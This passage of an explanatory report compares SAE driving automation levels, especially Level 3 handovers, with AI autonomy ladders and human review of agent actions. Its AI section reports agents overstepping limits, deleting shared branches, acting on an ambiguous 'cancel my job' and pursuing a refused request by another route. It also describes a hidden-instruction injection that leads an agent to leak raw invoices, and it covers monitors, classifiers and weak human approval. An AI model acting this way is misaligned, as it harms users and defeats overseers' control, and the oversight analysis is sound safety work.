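| December 2023 | Mercedes puts Drive Pilot on sale in the United States | 3 |
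| January to March 2026 | Mercedes and BMW confirm that they are dropping Level 3 from their facelifted saloons | 3 |

*Hands-Off, Eyes-Off Driving Coming to Consumer Vehicles* (Abuelsamid, 2023) gives the Super Cruise date, and the account of the selected customers comes from The Star (2020). Even earlier, in October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, became Waymo's first passenger to ride on public roads without a driver. He rode through Austin, Texas, in a small prototype with a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h).

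The levels look more like steps in private cars, which are a different product from taxis. Level 2 came before Level 3, and Consumer Reports notes that the public cannot yet buy a Level 4 car. This order may continue to hold if GM and Ford bring out Level 3 cars in 2028 and later improve them to Level 4. But it applies only to cars that people own, and even there the two German carmakers went up a level and came down again.

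Taxis could skip Level 3 because a taxi company chooses where its cars go. Waymo could start in one suburb of Phoenix, keep its cars inside the area it had prepared for, and then expand that area. Private buyers expect to drive outside any such area, so a carmaker needs a human to take over at the boundary.

### What SAE International says about the order

SAE International has never claimed that the levels would arrive in order. *Automated Driving*, its two-page summary of the 2014 first edition of the level definitions, states that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction". The 2021 edition calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only names. A Level 4 system is not "better" than a Level 2 or Level 3 one, or necessarily more technically sophisticated.

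The comparison with bus numbers goes too far, though, because the levels do have an order. Each one from 1 to 4 takes another part of the driving task away from the human. The 2014 summary that disclaims any market order also contains the phrase "a step-wise progression through the levels", which the 2021 edition repeats. SAE International is partly to blame if readers have taken the levels for steps.

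Carmakers have encouraged the same reading. Ford, General Motors, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Toyota and Volkswagen worked together on a project for the US road safety agency. Its final report, *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* (Tellis, Engelman and colleagues, 2016), stresses that higher levels include the functional capabilities of lower ones. This is true of functions such as steering and braking, but a higher-level system doesn't necessarily work everywhere a lower-level one does. Drive Pilot, for example, can't be used in towns.

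### Critics and their alternatives

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the levels cause confusion because they take an engineer's view instead of a driver's. Koopman (2021) proposes "vehicle automation modes" that sort cars by what their users are responsible for. He offers the modes as a complement to J3016 and would leave the levels to engineers. A shorter version, PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, warns that higher levels are "not a linear progression" and not necessarily safer.

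Even Consumer Reports, which tests cars, shows the confusion he describes, so buyers will probably share it. It tells readers that Levels 4 and 5 differ only in that people cannot take control of a Level 5 car. Under J3016, they differ in where the car can drive, and a Level 5 car may well have a steering wheel.

Mobileye, the supplier whose co-founder defended Level 3 in 2017, stopped using the level numbers with buyers. At the CES trade show in January 2023, its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said that the levels were "good for engineers" but that the industry needed "a product-oriented language" (Mobileye, 2023). His scheme classifies vehicles by whether the driver's eyes must be on the road, whether her hands must be on the wheel, and whether there is a driver at all. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2023), in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles*, present it as a way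 to define the interaction between human and machine.

Describing automation by what drivers may do with their eyes and hands has one clear advantage. J3016 puts hands-on and hands-free supervised driving in the same level, and according to Nelson Law's *I Can See Clearly Now that SAE J3016 is Gone*, consumers sometimes mistake the hands-free kind for Level 3 or 4. The label "eyes on, hands off" is hard to misunderstand. But "eyes off" omits whether the driver's safety depends on answering the takeover request, which is what a Level 3 driver most needs to know. A driver told only that she may take her eyes off the road could conclude that she may also close them.

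An older alternative to the single scale comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they divide any automated job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer rates each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. They argue that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so the designer has to consider how each choice affects the person who remains. A companion work, *Designing automation for human use*, judges a design mainly by its effects on human performance, such as mental workload.

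Mercedes's city system and Drive Pilot get similar ratings this way. In both, the car senses the road, interprets it, decides and steers. At Level 2 the driver also senses and interprets the road, as a check. Emergency braking also counts toward the ratings, although J3016 leaves it off the scale. But the commuter could not learn from four ratings whether she may watch a film, nor could a court learn who should have been watching the road.

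None of these schemes fixes the largest omission in the levels, which is the operating conditions. SAE International's examples of Level 4 include a system that only parks the car, and Waymo's taxis are also Level 4. A buyer or a city council would learn more from a list of the roads, speeds and weather a system can handle than from its level. The numbering also makes removing the human look like the goal, when a better-marked motorway or a supervised system that works on more roads might be a more useful improvement.

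### The case for keeping the levels

The best argument for the levels is that they specify who has to do what. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, explains the difference between Levels 3 and 4 in terms any driver could follow. If prompted, you will need to drive "in order to maintain safety" at Level 3 and "in order to reach your destination" at Level 4.

Lawmakers need this kind of boundary. To give drivers the right to look away, Germany had to say which systems the right applies to. In the United States, federal guidance issued in September 2016 made manufacturers responsible for classifying each system under SAE International's definitions, in both test vehicles and production cars. Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* adds that NHTSA would review the manufacturers' choices and tell them if it disagreed.

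Engineers also need a boundary, because they cannot decide whether to install backup brakes until they know whether anyone will be ready to press the pedal. In an interview about the 2021 edition, the head of the J3016 committee compared the standard to a constitution, which stays general while other groups write detailed definitions consistent with it (SAE International). In June 2026, China's standards authorities issued a new recommended national standard for driving automation levels, which 11 carmakers and suppliers helped to draft, according to 新浪网's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026).

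J3016's ban on fractional levels is also useful because the industry now sells "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" systems, which a buyer could easily suppose are most of the way to Level 3. The standard has no such levels, and a driver using one of these systems has to watch the road the whole time.

"Level 3" is therefore precise as a statement of duties, though it hardly means anything as a stage of technical progress. It would be a mistake to abolish the levels because people use them to describe such stages.

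### Three tests for an unstable step

Even if technology does not have to climb the levels in order, a company still has to decide whether any one of them is a stable place to stop. It can help to ask whether people behave as the level assumes, whether a maker can profit by stopping there, and whether a neighbouring level serves customers better.

Level 3 assumes that drivers will stop watching the road but stay awake and ready to take over, and drivers don't always behave this way. Some L3Pilot participants fell asleep, while the Dutch driving assessors kept watching the traffic. Bazilinskyy and colleagues concluded that using such a system safely requires active monitoring, which "blurs the distinction" between Levels 2 and 3. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because the researchers had also told the assessors that monitoring the system was their primary task. Honda's announcement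 says the driver may watch television in a traffic jam, but a footnote covering all the car's assistance functions asks drivers to pay "constant attention" to their surroundings.

Most drivers in the experiments answered takeover requests in easy conditions, so Level 3 does not fail outright in those conditions. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) says that BMW's system left the handover problem "managed rather than solved".

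The first generation of Level 3 systems was unprofitable. S&P Global calls these systems technically sound but "commercially unsustainable". It adds that they could not spread partly because UN Regulation 157 has no effect until a country writes it into national law, and only a few, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had done so. Makers of Level 2 systems face fewer legal hurdles once they have UN approval. Cheaper sensors and wider approval could still make Level 3 profitable.

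Levels 2 and 4 have also served most people better than Level 3. A driver who wants help on ordinary roads gets more of it from Level 2, and a person who cannot drive needs Level 4. BMW is now signalling a move towards Level 4, according to TechInsights. Level 3's future, if it has one, depends on the one group that neither level serves, car owners who want to work or watch something on long motorway journeys. They can't do so at Level 2, and they can't buy a Level 4 car.

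Level 2 does at least as badly as Level 3 on behaviour, because it requires drivers to supervise constantly and they stop within weeks. But it sells, and for most buyers neither neighbouring level is better, so it can be commercially stable despite being poor for safety. Level 2 has survived while Level 3 has struggled, which suggests that a level fails in the market much sooner for being unprofitable than for relying on wrong assumptions about drivers.

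### Scoring a dated promise

Forecasters who treat the levels as steps are likely to make two mistakes. They may predict when Level 4 will arrive by adding some years to the date for Level 3, although Waymo's Level 4 taxis were in service before Honda sold a Level 3 car. They may also treat "Level 3 by 2021" as a single event, although a company can announce a system, get it approved and sell it without many people ever using it.

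On 11 November 2020, Honda said it planned to start selling a Legend saloon with Level 3 equipment by 31 March 2021.

| Criterion | Result by 31 March 2021 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Yes, on 11 November 2020 | Yes |
| Approved | Yes, the Japanese transport ministry had already given its approval | Yes |
| Sold | Available from 5 March, but only on lease | Yes, if a lease counts |
| Widely used | No, Honda planned to make only 100 cars | No |

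Honda kept its promise 26 days before the deadline. A forecast that Japanese drivers would be using Level 3 by spring 2021 would still have been wrong, because Honda's 100 cars, at a list price of 11 million yen each, were closer to a demonstration than a market. Audi's promise for the A8 would have met only the first criterion.

Confidence should fall quickly from each of the four criteria to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives an announced system a 70 per cent chance of approval by its target date, an 80 per cent chance of being on sale by then if approved, and a 20 per cent chance of wide use by then if sold. The chance that it is on sale in time is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, and the chance of wide use is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 11 per cent. Two people could agree on all these probabilities and still appear to disagree about "Level 3 by 2028" if one meant the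 first car sold and the other meant a common feature.

A forecaster should therefore set a threshold for wide use in advance, for instance 1 per cent of new cars sold in a given country that year. The forecast should also name the operating conditions, because a system for traffic jams and one for motorways at 130 km/h would both count as Level 3. It should also say whether the system must still be on sale at the end of the forecast period. Americans became able to buy a Level 3 car in December 2023, but Mercedes's decision two years later began to reverse that.

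## What does Level 3 suggest for ladders of AI capability and autonomy?

The human's job is the part of Level 3 that matters most for AI. Several AI ladders now have a step at which the system works alone and calls someone when it needs approval or help. In three experiments from 2026, people who saw ordinary approval prompts let through 40 to 86 per cent of the actions they should have stopped. But only some of the lessons from Level 3 carry over, because a software agent, unlike a moving car, can often wait for an answer.

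### Ladders that rank AI

The scheme most similar to the driving levels is one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, cites J3016 as its model. It was meant to provide the same benefit, a common language for comparing systems and discussing risk.

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, grades AI performance against skilled adults. A "competent" system matches the median, an "expert" the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system beats everyone. The paper grades narrow tasks and general ability separately. It rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, superhuman at its one task, and ChatGPT only "emerging" as a general system.

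Autonomy has its own scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. Better performance makes more autonomy possible, but designers can choose to give a system less. For example, even when fully self-driving cars are common, someone learning to drive will still need a car with no automation.

This distinction is less clear in OpenAI's scheme. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five stages, which Bloomberg had obtained, as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. "Reasoners" describes an ability, while "agents" describes systems that take actions. According to Quartz, an agent could act for its user for "several days", but the reported definitions leave out what the user does during that time.

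*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its five levels only by the user's role. The user is an operator at Level 1, a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3, an approver at Level 4 and an observer at Level 5. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper shows how one agent, with the same model and tools, could handle the same research request at all five levels. On this account, the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and a better model does not automatically raise it.

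Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) borrow more directly in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapting the driving levels into grades based on how many tasks a system can do without oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts the schemes by whether they rank the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Feng and colleagues' version has at least one practical use, in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), with which companies can grade the risk of agents they build.

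Two newer schemes don't use levels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives each system a score from 0 to 100 per cent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that shares some authors with *Levels of AGI*, proposes a profile that shows what share of a human sample the system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and attention. A profile shows uneven ability better than a single level does, but it gives the user no instructions.

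The newest ladder in use covers AI research itself and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. According to these figures, AI "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while humans supervise, correct and approve.

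| Ladder | What it ranks | Its third level | The step most like driving Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, autonomy scale | How human and AI work together | AI as a collaborator | Level 4, AI as an expert |
| OpenAI's stages | A mixture of ability and activity | Agents | Agents, though the human's role is unstated |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | User as a consultant | Level 4, user as an approver |
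| AL0 to AL5 | How much of AI research the AI does | AI collaborates | AI leads |

"Level 3" therefore means something different on each of these ladders, and only on OpenAI's is it the step that resembles Level 3 driving.

### The agent that calls for help

The approver role described by Feng and colleagues is the best match for Level 3. The agent shows the user its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It contacts her only if it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Until then she can do other work, as a Level 3 driver can watch a film. When the agent does contact her, she has to make a good decision about work she has not been following.

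Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, moved close to this arrangement in August 2026. It used to ask permission before running most commands, like a car that asks before every lane change. Under the new default, "auto mode", a second AI model, a classifier, checks risky actions and blocks the dangerous ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval each time.

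Most research on human approval concerns the older arrangement, in which people receive requests constantly. Level 3 drivers had nearly the opposite problem, because requests to take over were rare and came when their minds were elsewhere.

### How well do people review an agent's actions?

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

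The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. According to Anthropic's figures on the overlap, the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 per cent. Adding the testers as a fallback would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

These figures may overstate the problem. The testers were working on someone else's project, had nothing to lose, and saw the dangerous command among a stream of routine ones. A person who gets one request a day might read it carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results when it announced the new default.

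Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. They probably allowed some of the others willingly, since 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68 per cent.

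Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They blocked only about 40 per cent of excessive actions overall, although deciding calmly in advance ought to have helped. Their ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably from the other groups'. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

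The third experiment shows how little a reviewer can learn from an ordinary prompt. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report and ask to send it. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has a harmless-sounding name.

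Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

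More information clearly helped. It is uncertain whether the last screen was better than the full log, because the plausible range for the difference includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Anthropic's testers did far worse than the people in the two smaller studies, perhaps because they saw only one bad request in a whole session, while the others saw six or seven among about a dozen requests. This is only a guess, since the tasks and the people also differed, but it fits the older research on watching for rare faults. Nearly all requests in everyday use are harmless, so the lowest figure is the most relevant for routine commands.

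### What people do outside experiments

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Users aren't necessarily careless in approving so many prompts, since most commands are safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come more from fatigue and pressure to deliver than from growing trust. The rejection rate for plans is more encouraging, because plans arrive less often and are easier to judge than a line of code. But people may also reject a plan just because they'd prefer a different one.

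Some users stop answering approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge.

Other evidence points to better adaptation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

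That is closer to Level 2 supervision than to Level 3, and it contrasts with the behavior of the drivers who supervised their cars less closely within weeks. Programmers may have better reason to keep watching, since the agent is doing their own work. But they also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approvals, and the data doesn't show how many harmful actions the programmers missed.

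Inside AI companies, people see much less of what agents do. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic figures of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people read about 50 and the rest get only automated checks. At that rate, reviewers would need almost two years to read 5,000 flagged transcripts from a single incident, though a company would presumably speed up in an emergency.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

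AI agents often avoid the hardest constraint on a Level 3 handover, which is that the car keeps moving while its driver works out what to do. An agent waiting for permission to delete a folder does no damage. The agent's minimum risk manoeuvre can also be simple. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software ends the process if repeated blocks would normally bring in a human but there is nobody to ask.

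However, waiting for a human slows an agent down. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time idle, waiting for human input. A company racing its competitors has a strong reason to avoid that delay by removing the human. Stopping could also cause harm, for example if an agent pauses halfway through moving a customer database.

The agent also has to wait while a person reviews its behaviour. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Three minutes would be a respectable takeover time for office work, but the agent could keep working throughout the review.

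A reviewer may also be worse off than a driver because the relevant evidence can lie many steps back, whereas a driver can look up and see most of the traffic that matters. Extra time doesn't help if the screen doesn't show that evidence. When a violation ran through several steps, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the full log and seven of 30 with the statement of consequences.

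Some AI agent actions, like a car crash, cannot be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the nearly one million agent actions it sampled appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. However, an AI model classified them, and some may have been simulations.

An agent's ability to wait for an answer helps only if it realises it should ask. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In another, the agent deleted shared copies after a vague request to tidy up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code). A Level 3 car can check itself against a defined set of operating conditions, whereas an agent usually has to infer the limits of its authority from a sentence or two.

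Agents have some ability to recognize when they need help. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Morris and colleagues consider knowing when to ask for help necessary for general intelligence and for higher autonomy.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, and the agent continued by another approach. Feng and colleagues raise a worse possibility, without precedent in the history of Level 3, that an agent with its own aims could gradually persuade a bored user to approve risky actions.

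### Advice for ladder builders, with objections

Capability and the human's role belong on separate scales. Mercedes's two American systems showed the confusion that results when people mistake one for the other. *Levels of AGI* and Feng and colleagues' scheme already separate them.

The objection is that autonomy and capability are hard to separate in practice. Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy by running an agent alone and then adding human help until it succeeds often enough. A better model needs less help, so the test partly measures capability, and an easy set of tasks would give any agent a higher level. It would be cleaner if the developer declared the human's role first and testers then checked whether the agent and a typical user succeed together in those roles. Feng and colleagues also propose a certificate from an outside body that sets the agent's maximum level and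 must be renewed when the agent gets new tools. Such a certificate would suit this approach.

A ladder should also state exactly what the human must do at each step, and somebody should test whether ordinary people can do it. This advice has the most evidence behind it, from both the driving experiments and the approval experiments. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Nobody has yet published such a test of the people who review what AI companies' monitors flag.

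Reviewers who suspect a test will be more careful than usual, so the results will overstate how well they normally review. People can also use a bad result to argue for removing the human reviewer instead of improving the reviewer's job. Anthropic's experiment supported a decision to remove the human, which was probably right for routine commands. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its experiment didn't test how well they do that.

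Every step that relies on a human needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds, such as the automatic stop in UN Regulation 157. For an agent, the rule could be to pause, undo the last action or end the task, and it should apply as soon as a flag is raised. In the OpenAI incident, a pause at the first flag would have prevented more than two and a half hours of further activity. This is only one incident, and there is no comparable record of how often Level 3 cars had to stop automatically.

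Pausing an agent for every one of 100,000 weekly flags would interrupt a lot of harmless work, and people who find checks tiresome switch them off. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting with permission checks bypassed. A narrower rule would pause the agent only before actions that can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable, which would at least let reviewers know when to slow down.

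The steps may not arrive in order, and some may not find users. OpenAI's stages already overlap. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company used around 10,000 coordinated agents to produce a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That project had agents, an invention and something close to an organisation, which are stages three, four and five.

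The idea that an awkward middle step may go unused is weaker because it is inferred from a single case. An approval step in software needs none of the costly hardware that helped make Level 3 cars unprofitable, so a company can keep it for the few customers who want it. Anthropic's research figures also look more like gradual progress than a jump past the middle step, with AI collaborating on most of the work before it leads much of it. In Claude Code, the user can press two keys to switch between approving each action and letting the classifier decide, so neither step has to replace the other.
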